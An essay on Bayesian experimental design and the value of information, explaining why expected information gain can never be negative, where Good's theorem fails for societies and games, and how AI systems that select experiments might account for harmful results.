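# When an experiment's expected information has negative value, and how to put that cost into the choice of experiments

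## Experiments, beliefs and the worth of information

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose what to measure next. Its most common rule is to run the experiment with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about some question. This quantity is never negative, so a system that ranks experiments by it can never count an experiment's findings as a loss. In most laboratories this does no harm. But if an experiment shows that a dangerous technique works, and someone who wants to use the technique learns of the result, society may be worse off than if nobody had run the experiment. The rule may still have ranked that experiment first.

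So an experiment's information can have a negative expected value, at least for a society. The problem is how to account for that cost when choosing experiments, and stating it properly requires a few definitions.

### Beliefs before and after a result

An experiment, or design, is a choice of what to measure. Statisticians write it $\xi$. It yields a result $y$ that the experimenter does not know in advance; if she could predict it exactly, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) remark in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, she would have no reason to run the experiment. The question she wants to answer is $\theta$. Her prior $p(\theta)$ is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible answers beforehand. She also needs a model $p(y\mid\theta,\xi)$ of how likely each result would be if a given answer were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into her posterior, the probabilities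 she holds after seeing the result:

$$p(\theta\mid y,\xi)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi).$$

Before running anything she can also ask what she expects to see. Averaging the model over her prior gives the predictive distribution,

$$p(y\mid\xi)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi),$$

which holds the probabilities of the experiment's possible results as they look in advance.

One example is the technique test. An experimenter gives a technique a probability of 0.2 of working, and if it works, somebody could use it to do harm. She has a perfect test, which comes out positive if the technique works and negative if it does not. Her predictive distribution is then 0.2 for a positive result and 0.8 for a negative one, and her posterior will be either 1 or 0. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is $0.2\times1+0.8\times0=0.2$, which is her prior. The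 expected posterior equals the prior for every experiment, perfect or not, so she can expect to become more certain but not to move towards a particular answer.

### How much an experiment teaches

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a set of probabilities $p$ it is

$$H[p]=-\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta),$$

in units of bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. The experimenter's prior about the technique comes to

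$$H=-0.2\log_2 0.2-0.8\log_2 0.8\approx 0.464+0.258=0.722\text{ bits}.$$

The statistician Dennis Lindley took this measure over from Claude Shannon's theory of communication in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, and used it to compare experiments. The expected information gain of a design is the prior entropy minus the posterior entropy, averaged over the results that the experimenter might see:

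$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)]\big].$$

The technique test removes all uncertainty whatever its result, so its expected information gain is the full 0.722 bits, the maximum for any experiment on this question.

The same quantity has another name, the mutual information between question and result, and another formula:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{p(y\mid\xi)}\right].$$

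The expression in brackets compares how likely the result was given the true answer with how likely it looked in advance. For the technique test, a positive result contributes $\log_2(1/0.2)\approx2.32$ bits and a negative one $\log_2(1/0.8)\approx0.32$, and the weighted average is again 0.722. The positive result is the one a worried outsider would least want circulated, but by this measure it carries about seven times as much information as the negative one, simply because it was less likely.

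An experiment scored by mutual information gets zero if its result has no bearing on the question and a positive score otherwise. A single result can still leave someone less certain than before. For example, a quiz contestant might give a statement a probability of 0.2 of being true, then ask a friend who is right four times in five. If the friend calls it true, the contestant's probability rises to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.722 bits to 1 bit. If the friend calls it false, the probability drops to about 0.06. On average, the friend's answer still provides 0.18 bits of information.

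In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that that answer isn't a loss. An observation that spreads out someone's beliefs is a sign that their earlier confidence may have been misplaced, and they should neither regret nor discard it. He instead measures the information in a single result by comparing the best decision given that result with the decision the person would otherwise have made, judging both by the posterior. Under this measure, the information in a result is never negative, and averaging over results gives the same expected gain as before.

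### What the learning is worth

Bits measure how much someone learns. What the learning is worth is a separate matter, and decision theory has its own scale for it. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Write $V(p)$ for the expected utility of the best action open to someone with beliefs $p$. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after seeing the result, minus that of deciding now:

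$$\mathrm{VoI}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[V(p(\theta\mid y,\xi))\big]-V(p(\theta)).$$

Medical statisticians can use the value of information to decide when to stop enrolling patients in a trial. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) says enrollment should stop when the value of the data from the next group of patients falls below the cost per patient.

Suppose the contestant in the quiz earns a point for calling the statement correctly. Without help, the best call is "false", which is right 80% of the time. If the friend says "false", the contestant still says "false". If the friend says "true", the odds are even, so either call does equally well. Averaged over the friend's two answers, the chance of a point is still 80%, so the friend supplied 0.18 bits of information that had no value to the contestant.

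The scales agree exactly when a forecaster announces a probability for each possible answer and her utility is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Her best policy is to announce what she believes, her expected utility is then minus the entropy of her beliefs, and the value of information to her equals the expected information gain. DeGroot works through this case, and Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) uses the idea to justify Lindley's measure. Bernardo wanted a justification because a scientist typically has no clear idea of the utility of the results. Lindley had similarly described his own purpose as "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

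This seems a fair defence of using bits for much of science, but it also shows that bits leave out what people do with the information. Expected information gain is the value of information to a forecaster who only states her beliefs and whose payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else does. A perfect test of a harmless technique and a perfect test of a dangerous one therefore both score 0.722 bits if each has a prior of 0.2.

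The general theory is wider than that. Lindley's later formulation, which Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, take as the basis of the whole field, picks the design that maximises

$$U(\xi)=\int\max_{d}\left[\int U(d,\theta,\xi,y)\,p(\theta\mid y,\xi)\,d\theta\right]p(y\mid\xi)\,dy,$$

where $d$ is the decision that follows the experiment. The utility may depend on the decision, the truth, the design and the result. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) uses a similar form, with a utility $u(\xi,y,\theta)$ that has no separate decision in it. Nothing in either formula stops someone from giving a result a large negative number because of what other people would do with it.

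The costs that statisticians subtract in practice differ from the harm a result can do. Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* allows for costs that vary with the choice of experiment, presumably such as time on an instrument. Those costs are the same whatever the experiment finds, whereas the harm in the technique test would come from a positive result. Replacing bits with utility isn't enough to capture that harm. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) scores a design by how much it should improve the best available decision, but its formula has only one decision maker. Free information can have negative expected value when other people are involved, but a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good rules this out for a lone ideal decision maker.

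### Machines that choose experiments

For decades the rule was mostly theoretical. When Chaloner and Verdinelli reviewed the field in 1995, they knew of only one case study in which scientists had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a real experiment before running it. Computation was a large part of the difficulty, because scoring one design requires simulating many results and, for each of them, running a further simulation to estimate how probable that result was. Rainforth and colleagues describe how newer methods have reduced this computation.

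The question of harmful results matters now because AI systems have begun to choose experiments, some of them by expected information gain. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model proposes candidate equations for an unknown process. A numerical engine fits the equations and weighs them against the data, and the system then runs the experiment with the largest expected information gain about both the right equation and its parameters. On four simulated science benchmarks, its final predictions were more accurate than those of every rival tested. A person still sets the question for that system. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes one that also chooses what to investigate, guided by "Bayesian surprise", roughly the size of the shift in the system's beliefs. Domain experts found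 two-thirds of its discoveries surprising too. Such a system could start investigating a dangerous question that nobody had asked.

The best measurement of skill comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets their results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so a model can't score well just by programming well. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Among leading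 models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Some of that speed is specific to the measure. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. The tasks also give quick, clear feedback on progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They found no submission, from models or people, with a structural component that was new to the literature. The test also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, which is where a hazardous line of research would begin.

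In Cang (2026), *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, two AI agents had to find an unknown equation by choosing measurements. Cang had hidden a narrow peak in 7% of one input's range, where there was no starting data. Random sampling would have hit that region in 82% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 hit it in 19 of 32 trials, and GPT-6.1-Sol in only one. GPT-6.1-Sol kept measuring where its leading equations disagreed most, but those equations were all smooth curves that agreed where there was no data. Neither agent was computing expected information gain, but a system that did so with the same candidate equations should have much the same blind spot, because the score comes entirely from the model's own predictions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model enters the calculation through both the posterior and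 the predictive distribution, so a wrong model can make a poor experiment look highly informative.

If the technique test is among such a system's candidates, its 0.722 bits may well put it first. The designers can respond in three main ways. They can estimate how much worse off society should expect to be once others have the result, and subtract that harm, multiplied by some weight, from the experiment's benefit. They can instead penalize the experiment for each bit it reveals about a question they have marked as dangerous, so that they don't have to estimate the harm itself. Or they can leave the score alone and add a veto that forbids any experiment whose estimated hazard passes a limit, whatever its benefit, as in the "Scientist AI" design of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Which of these is best depends a good deal on whether other people would learn the result and act on it, and on whether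 anyone can estimate the harm well enough to set a penalty or a limit.

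## The case that free information never hurts

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less. Someone betting on a horse could work out its chance of winning from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and everything else they know about the race. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is unclear why the one based on more evidence is a better guide. As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), I. J. Good answered ten years later in a three-page note. He proved that someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

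If that holds for a society as well as for a gambler, an experiment's findings are never a reason not to run it. Any danger comes from what people do afterwards, and it is better to address those actions than to forgo the experiment.

### The proof

Write $u(a,\theta)$ for the utility of an act $a$ when the truth is $\theta$. Someone who decides now picks the act with the highest expected utility under her prior:

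$$V(p)=\max_a\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

Suppose she could first run an experiment $\xi$ at no cost. After a result $y$, each act has the expected utility

$$U(a\mid y)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid y,\xi)\,u(a,\theta).$$

Her posteriors average out to her prior, so averaging $U(a\mid y)$ over the possible results gives back the expected utility that the act has today. Deciding now is therefore worth the maximum of the averages,

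$$V(p)=\max_a\sum_y p(y\mid\xi)\,U(a\mid y).$$

If she waits, she can pick a different act for each result, which is worth the average of the maxima,

$$\sum_y p(y\mid\xi)\,\max_a U(a\mid y).$$

Now take the act she would choose today and call it $a_0$. Whatever the result, the best act is at least as good as $a_0$:

$$\max_a U(a\mid y)\;\ge\;U(a_0\mid y)\quad\text{for every }y.$$

Averaging both sides over the results gives the value of waiting on the left and the value of deciding now on the right, so the value of information is never below zero. This is because she can always look at the result and then do what she was going to do anyway. She gains something if at least one possible result would make her drop $a_0$ for a better act.

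Suppose that in the technique test, society acts as a single decision maker and there are no others. Applying the technique loses 10 units of utility and gains 30 if it works, which has probability 0.2. Without a test, applying it has an expected utility of $0.2\times30-10=-4$, so society should leave it alone and get 0. After a perfect test, society applies the technique only if the result is positive, for a net gain of 20. Deciding after the test therefore has an expected utility of $0.2\times20+0.8\times0=4$, compared with 0 without it, so the information is worth $+4$.

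A graph gives another proof. If $p$ is the probability that the technique works, the value of the best act is $V(p)=\max(0,\,30p-10)$, which is flat up to $p=1/3$ and rises after that. A perfect test moves $p$ to 0 or 1, so the expected value after the test lies on the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. At $p=0.2$ the line is at 4 and the curve is at 0. An imperfect test gives a shorter line. If the test is right four times in five, a positive result has probability 0.32 and raises $p$ to 0.5, where applying the technique is worth 5, so the test is worth $0.32\times5=1.6$. The curve never rises above such a line, because the maximum of several straight lines always bends upwards.

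Some evidence is worthless because it can't move beliefs off the flat part. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that information has positive value exactly when it could move a person's beliefs out of the region where their current choice is best. For society, that region runs from 0 to $1/3$. A test that is right only 60% of the time could raise the probability to 0.27 at most, so society would leave the technique alone whatever the result.

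### Earlier proofs, and when one experiment beats another

Good wasn't the first to prove this, and he made no great claims of originality. Frank Ramsey had drawn the upward-bending curve in a two-page manuscript of the 1920s, which Brian Skyrms found among Ramsey's papers in 1986. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms shows that Ramsey also covered experiments that shift the probability of the thing that matters without settling it. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, after a year at Cambridge. She considers a bettor who faces a long series of gambles, such as flips of coins from a mixed bag. If red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, a bettor who learns each coin's colour before choosing a gamble can expect to win at least as much as one who knows only the average for the bag. Hosiasson's result covers only bets of this kind, but Torsell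 finds the core of Good's argument in it. L. J. Savage then proved the general theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using the same theory of expected utility as Good.

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied the broader question of when one experiment is better than another for everybody. Experiment B is a garbled version of experiment A if someone could produce B's results by adding noise to A's, without knowing the truth. The test that is right four times in five is a garbled version of the perfect test, since anyone could imitate it by randomly flipping the perfect test's result one time in five. Blackwell proved that A is worth at least as much as B to every decision maker, whatever their prior and utilities, if and only if B is a garbled version of A. Good's theorem is the special case where B is pure noise, which is equivalent to running no experiment.

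Many pairs of experiments fail this standard. For example, a sensitive test might pass every working technique and half of the ones that don't work, while a strict test might pass half of the working techniques and none of the others. At the usual application cost of 10, the strict test is worth 2 to society and the sensitive test is worth nothing. If the application cost were 4, the sensitive test would be worth 1.6 and the strict test 0.6. Expected information gain ranks the strict test higher in both cases, 0.27 bits to 0.17, because it ignores the application cost. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the same point about robot laboratories, where a measurement can distinguish two models without changing any decision, while a less informative one can determine which action to take.

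So measuring information in bits can mislead about which experiment to run, but not about whether the information could do harm, at least for a lone decision maker. By Blackwell's theorem, she also has nothing to gain by blurring or censoring her own results.

### Why information gain has a floor of zero

Good's theorem, that free information never has negative expected value, holds for any utility function. The forecaster in Bernardo's argument has a logarithmic payoff, which makes the expected value of information equal to the expected information gain, so expected information gain can't be negative.

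*Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie, 2019) extends Bernardo's argument from the logarithmic score to every "strictly proper" scoring rule, meaning any payment scheme under which a forecaster does best, on average, only by reporting exactly what she believes. Each rule has its own measure of uncertainty, and the forecaster's best experiment is the one she expects to reduce that uncertainty most. Good's theorem also covers all of these rules, so replacing Shannon's entropy with another of these measures wouldn't give any experiment a negative score.

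Designers therefore cannot make a pure information-gain system careful by tuning it. Whatever prior, model, measure of uncertainty or number of lookahead steps they choose, the lowest possible score for an experiment is still zero. The system may pass over the technique test because another experiment offers more bits, but never because of what the test might reveal. If the designers delete the dangerous question from the list of questions the system is meant to answer, the test scores zero, the same as an experiment that provides no information, unless it also bears on a question still on the list, in which case its score is positive. To make the system avoid a result, they have to add a negative term to the score.

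People who hold that free information never hurts would leave this cost out of the choice of experiments. They think the system has no reason to avoid a result, so they see no defect in an objective that can't lead it to avoid one.

### What AI science systems reward

Designers use objectives of this kind for good reason. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), policies that chose experiments by expected information gain extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best language model using prompting alone, although the two tied on one dataset. *ATLAS* (2026) estimates expected information gain from how strongly a set of candidate models disagree about an experiment's outcome.

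*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) describes CARTOGRAPH, a system that at first seems as if it might limit experimentation. It makes three decisions for an AI scientist: select, resolve and refuse. It starts with a library of rival models and identifies the mechanisms they still disagree about. To select an experiment, it calculates how much each candidate should reduce the remaining variance in the strengths of those mechanisms. This measure isn't quite information gain, but neither can be negative, and the two agree closely in practice. On a simulated system with eight mechanisms, CARTOGRAPH picked the best available experiment in 65% of trials, and a version of expected information gain did so in 63%. CARTOGRAPH resolves a question when no disagreement is left.

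CARTOGRAPH gives no identification when even the best model in the library fits the data badly. Shah and Kartik tested this on three ways a body might process a drug, none of them in the library. Each time, CARTOGRAPH first named a model and then withdrew the identification as the errors grew. They also applied it to 40 positive claims from A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory. It flagged all four claims that a later manual analysis found inconclusive and passed 32 of the 36 that the analysis confirmed.

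This is a useful guard against false conclusions, but not against harm. A dangerous technique that fits the library well raises no flag. Even when CARTOGRAPH does raise one, it does not name a model, but its loop still goes on to the next experiment.

AutoDiscovery, the system that chooses its own questions, has a different reward. Its Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The average of this divergence over an experiment's possible results is exactly the expected information gain. Agarwal and colleagues give a hypothesis a reward of 1 if the evidence moves the system's average belief across one half, and 0 otherwise, rather than using the divergence itself. If the hypothesis is that the technique works and the system starts with a belief of 0.2, a convincing positive result,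 which is the dangerous one, gets the full reward and a negative result gets none. The search also favours branches that have produced surprises, so a positive result makes follow-up work on the technique more likely.

A later version changes the reward but not this feature. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, noticed that the system was still rewarded for findings that its earlier discoveries already implied. They now update its beliefs with those discoveries before scoring a new hypothesis, and they steer the search away from areas it has already explored. This raised the number of real surprises by about 31%. A result now counts as a surprise if it moves the belief by at least 0.3. A positive result on the technique therefore still counts, because it moves the belief by 0.8, and a negative result still doesn't,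 because it moves the belief by only 0.2.

Neither CARTOGRAPH's score nor either version of AutoDiscovery's reward includes a term for harm. But AutoDiscovery only analyses existing datasets and runs no laboratory experiments. Agarwal and colleagues also say they remain cautious about such systems without guardrails, scepticism and peer review, all of which would operate outside the reward.

Broader proposals do include risk. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sketches a schematic objective for AI science with coefficients for information, cost and risk. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says a realistic utility function for experiments should include time, equipment, scarce samples, the chance of failure, safety and environmental risk, and the scientific importance of the knowledge. The safety risk seems to be that of carrying out the experiment,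 and the knowledge appears only as a benefit, as Good's theorem would lead one to expect.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem has conditions, and philosophers have spent decades studying what happens when they don't hold. The most obvious condition is that the evidence must be free. If the technique test costs 5, society loses 1 by running it, but only because of the price, since the information is still worth 4.

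The decision maker must also respond sensibly to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Ordinary overreaction can also make a test harmful. Take the test that is right 60% of the time, which a sensible society would ignore. If officials treat a positive result as proof and apply the technique, they gain 20 with probability 0.12 and lose 10 with probability 0.32, so the test has a value of $-0.8$. However, the theorem doesn't require Bayes' rule. Skyrms shows that it also holds for much vaguer kinds of learning, as long as the person now trusts the beliefs she will come to hold.

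The argument also depends on precise probabilities. Suppose society has a better prospect, an application that works with a known probability of 0.5 and so is worth $0.5\times30-10=5$. A light on the apparatus turns green or red. Green means "works" if the electrician wired it one way and "fails" if he wired it the other way, and nobody can assign a probability to either wiring. After the light comes on, the probability that the technique works could be anything from 0 to 1. A society that judges each act by its worst admissible probability will then decline the application and get 0 instead of 5.

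Statisticians call this effect dilation. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that Good's theorem fails under the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs. They prefer theories that permit someone to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. Whether free information can hurt depends largely on when the person decides. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, lets the decision maker choose a whole plan before the signal arrives. One such plan is to ignore the light, so the value of information then can't fall below zero.

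Other failures come from giving up the standard theory of expected utility. Iskandar credits Wakker with showing that people whose preferences don't follow it can have reason to avoid information. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them, can also lead someone to refuse free information. In one example, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that he would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box. He refuses a free look inside it because he knows he would take both boxes after looking, which would be a sign that the closed one is empty.

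Finally, learning must not change the payoffs. In a film that Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he makes sure that it is dry by lighting it. Schwarz gives another example in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. A reader would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but if she first learns who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and she will choose the biography. She is right to avoid the free information. The proof uses the same $u(a,\theta)$ for the decision now and the decision later, but here the utility of reading the novel falls once she learns who the villain is. Schwarz points out that learning the villain's identity also changes what she knows, and that this change is what ruins the book.

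The theorem fails in the same way when other people react to the information. In the technique test, leaving the technique alone is worth 0 to society even if it works, provided nobody else acts on it. Once a positive result reaches someone who would use the technique to do harm, leaving it alone is worth less than 0. This loss comes from others learning that the technique works, so it can occur even if society updates its beliefs perfectly. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that others' responses to information can reduce welfare.

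For a society choosing experiments, this seems to me a much more serious exception than the others. Better training might cure officials of overreaction, and a firm plan deals with the warning light, but even a society of perfect reasoners would have to worry about who reads its results. King remarks that AI suits science partly because "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world isn't trying to deceive the scientist. The remark applies only to the thing under study, not to the people who learn about it.

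### Run the experiment and govern the use

A defender of free information can accept all this and still keep the objective unchanged. If the harm comes from people who misuse a result, society can keep the result inside the laboratory, license the technique, watch for misuse and punish it. Good's theorem does apply to a result that nobody else learns, so a test of the technique is worth its full 4 if the result stays secret.

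Knowing about a danger also helps people prepare for it. Suppose the technique will cause society a loss of 30 if it works, whether or not anyone tests it, and a countermeasure that costs 10 would prevent the loss. Without a test, society does best to go unprotected, with an expected loss of 6. With a test, it buys the countermeasure only after a positive result, and the expected loss falls to 2. The test is again worth 4, but here its value is purely defensive.

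The policy also appeals to designers, because they can keep a score that measures only learning and don't have to guess at the harm in thousands of experiments, almost all of them harmless. The people who control publication and access judge the harm instead, after the result is in, when they know whether there is anything to protect.

Suppose the result of the test in the original example leaks, and only a positive result leads others to do harm. The test is still worth running if that harm averages less than 20 per positive result, because the expected harm is then below $0.2\times20=4$, the test's expected benefit. If the harm averages more than 20, society is better off not running the test, even though the information is free.

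## The case that information can hurt a society

A society can lose by learning something even when nobody in it wishes anyone harm. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer showed how this happens when public news arrives before people can insure one another. News can also do damage by changing what other people do, as when someone would misuse a dangerous technique once he knew it worked. Good's theorem covers neither case, because it is about one person choosing alone.

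### News that comes before the insurance

Two neighbours farm opposite banks of a river. Each year the river floods one bank or the other, with equal probability. The farmer on the flooded side harvests 1 sack of grain and the other harvests 49. Both dislike risk, and the utility of a harvest to either of them is its square root, so an extra sack matters much more to someone who has 1 than to someone who has 49. A farmer who relies on her own field has an expected utility of

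$$\tfrac12\sqrt{49}+\tfrac12\sqrt{1}=4.$$

If the two agree in winter to share whatever they harvest, each is sure of 25 sacks, which have a utility of 5.

Now suppose that, before the farmers have agreed to anything, a forecaster announces which bank will flood. The farmer on the dry side no longer has a reason to sign, since she would be giving away 24 sacks for nothing. Each farmer keeps her own harvest, and her expected utility, calculated before the announcement, drops from 5 to 4. The forecast is free and true and carries one bit of information. Since 16 sacks for certain would also have a utility of 4, each farmer would give up as many as 9 of her 25 sacks to prevent the announcement. Hirshleifer reached the same conclusion about a community of risk-averse traders, who would pay an outsider not to reveal the news before the market opened.

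Good's proof assumes that the choice available before the news is still available afterwards, which isn't true here. A farmer can ignore the forecast herself, but her neighbour must also sign the agreement, and she can't make him or her ignore the forecast.

If the farmers sign their agreement before the forecast, it changes nothing. Hirshleifer thought it more reasonable to assume that people have usually made their arrangements before news comes out, which limits how often the loss should occur. He also allowed that news can improve production. Suppose a farmer who expects a flood can plant something hardier and harvest 9 sacks instead of 1. Without an agreement, the forecast then gives each farmer an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{49}+\tfrac12\sqrt{9}=5$, the same as sharing without a forecast. Although the two farms produce eight more sacks between them, neither farmer is better off.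 If they sign first, each gets 29 sacks, so both benefit from the forecast.

Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Drèze with seeing it first. Hatchondo also cites Schlee's result that, when people can trade only after the news, better public information typically makes everyone worse off if society's total wealth isn't at risk. The farmers meet that last condition because they always have 50 sacks between them.

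The real-world evidence in Hatchondo's paper is suggestive at best. In a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57% of those interviewed declined a free test for the gene, partly for fear of losing health insurance. The US Federal Reserve made two unscheduled cuts to interest rates in 2001. Trading in interest rate futures usually rises sharply on the day before a scheduled announcement, but it didn't before those two cuts, so some people may have missed their chance to hedge. That counts as a loss only if the usual trading is hedging and not speculation. Hatchondo's model also includes cases where better information helps, because people disagree too much to insure one another until it brings their beliefs closer together.

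Hirshleifer worried more that people would spend too much on finding things out. In his model economy, identical corn growers don't know which of two harvests is coming. A grower who alone learns the answer, and bets on it before the others hear, raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.88. If all of them learn it at once, prices adjust and everyone's expected utility stays at 9.54. He compares this to a horse race that costs 100 dollars to stage and provides 5 dollars' worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. Owners who each feel sure of winning will stage it anyway. So a laboratory's eagerness to run a test is a poor guide to the result's value to everyone else.

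Hirshleifer uses "foreknowledge" for advance knowledge of events, such as floods, that happen whether or not anyone predicts them. He uses "discovery" for learning facts that stay hidden until somebody looks, and his example is an alloy with a melting point high enough to make fusion power cheap. He found that much the same analysis applies to both, but the difference matters when choosing experiments, because people might never learn what an untested technique can do, while they will learn of a flood when it arrives even if the forecaster said nothing.

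### When others act on the news

While the farmers lose because a contract disappears, *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which drivers lose because they all make sensible use of a traffic report.

Each morning 4,000 people drive to work by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes $20+45=65$ minutes. A four-minute shortcut links the two narrow roads, but it is open only one day in ten, and a driver who finds it closed has to turn back. Without knowing whether it is open, drivers do better not to try it. Now suppose that, with a reliable daily report, all drivers know before they leave. On days when the shortcut is open, everyone takes it, so all 4,000 cars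 use both narrow roads and the trip takes $40+4+40=84$ minutes. The average trip over all days rises from 65 minutes to 66.9. No driver gains by ignoring the report, because the old route would take 85 minutes on the days when the shortcut is open.

When several people are making decisions, information can leave some or all of them worse off. In *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) construct games in which information helps both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who doesn't, and games in which it hurts both. Some of their examples are coordination games, where one would expect public information to help people act together.

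Later work by the same group, *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003), describes a class of games in which more information is good for everybody. The condition is that one combination of payoffs, among all those the players could reach with the information, is best for every player. That combination is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives anyone more. A lone decision maker always meets the condition, so Blackwell's comparison of experiments is a special case. The drivers don't meet it, because each would most like to have the shortcut to herself.

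The condition is also necessary in a weaker sense. Bassan and colleagues show that if a set of possible payoffs has a simple enough shape but no such common best point, some game with those payoffs has a player who does better in an equilibrium with less information. The possible payoffs alone therefore can't rule out harm when interests diverge, though information need not do harm in every such game. To tell whether it does, one has to look at how the players would behave.

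Blackwell's ranking of experiments also means less for welfare in games. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) extends the ranking to sources that give public information to several players. One source dominates another if it can match the other's equilibrium outcomes in every game, but it need not make anyone better off.

The structure of a society can determine whether public information helps or hurts it. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), people want to act in step with others, and some of them overreact to a noisy public announcement. The announcement lowers total welfare if and only if the network contains people who are both unusually central, which makes them overreact more, and widely followed, which spreads the error. In the same model, someone may reasonably withhold information to avoid this distortion, but she ignores how much it would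 have helped others coordinate, so society often ends up with too little public information.

### Zero-sum conflicts

According to Bassan and colleagues, none of these surprises occurs in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, provided that the players start from common beliefs. In such games, information can't hurt a player who alone receives it, but it can hurt a player if the other side receives it too.

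*What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example of harmful information that can be described as a game of hide-and-seek. A seeker and a hider each choose one of two rooms. The seeker gets a point if they choose the same room and the light there works. The front light always works, and the back light works with probability 0.5. If neither player knows whether the back light works, the seeker wins a third of the time with best play on both sides. If both find out, the hider goes to the back room whenever it is dark and can't lose. When the back light works, the seeker wins half the time, so her overall chance falls to a quarter. If she alone finds out, her chance rises to a half.

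The same fact about a light bulb helps the seeker if she alone knows it and hurts her if both sides know it. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that when only one side learns more, its payoff cannot fall, even though the other side knows about the advantage. When both sides learn the same thing, further information can help and hurt a given side in almost any pattern.

Small departures from these conditions are enough to bring back the other surprising results. For example, *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes a non-zero-sum game between two teams in which more information makes every member of both teams worse off.

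### How general is the problem?

Bertschinger and colleagues have the most sweeping result. They prove that, barring special coincidences, every game can have a negative marginal value of information for a player. Let $V$ be the player's expected utility and $f$ the amount of information she gets, for example in bits. Both depend on a list of numbers $\theta$ that describe the noise in what she observes, such as the rate of false alarms and the rate of misses. For a small change $\delta\theta$ in that noise, the value per unit of information is

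$$\frac{\nabla V\cdot\delta\theta}{\nabla f\cdot\delta\theta},$$

the change in utility divided by the change in information. The gradients $\nabla V$ and $\nabla f$ are the directions of change that raise $V$ and $f$ fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, some small change raises $f$ and lowers $V$. With two or more kinds of noise to vary, it would be a coincidence if they lined up. A similar argument shows that a change can often raise the amount of information and make all the players worse off, though not in a game where their payoffs always add up to the same total.

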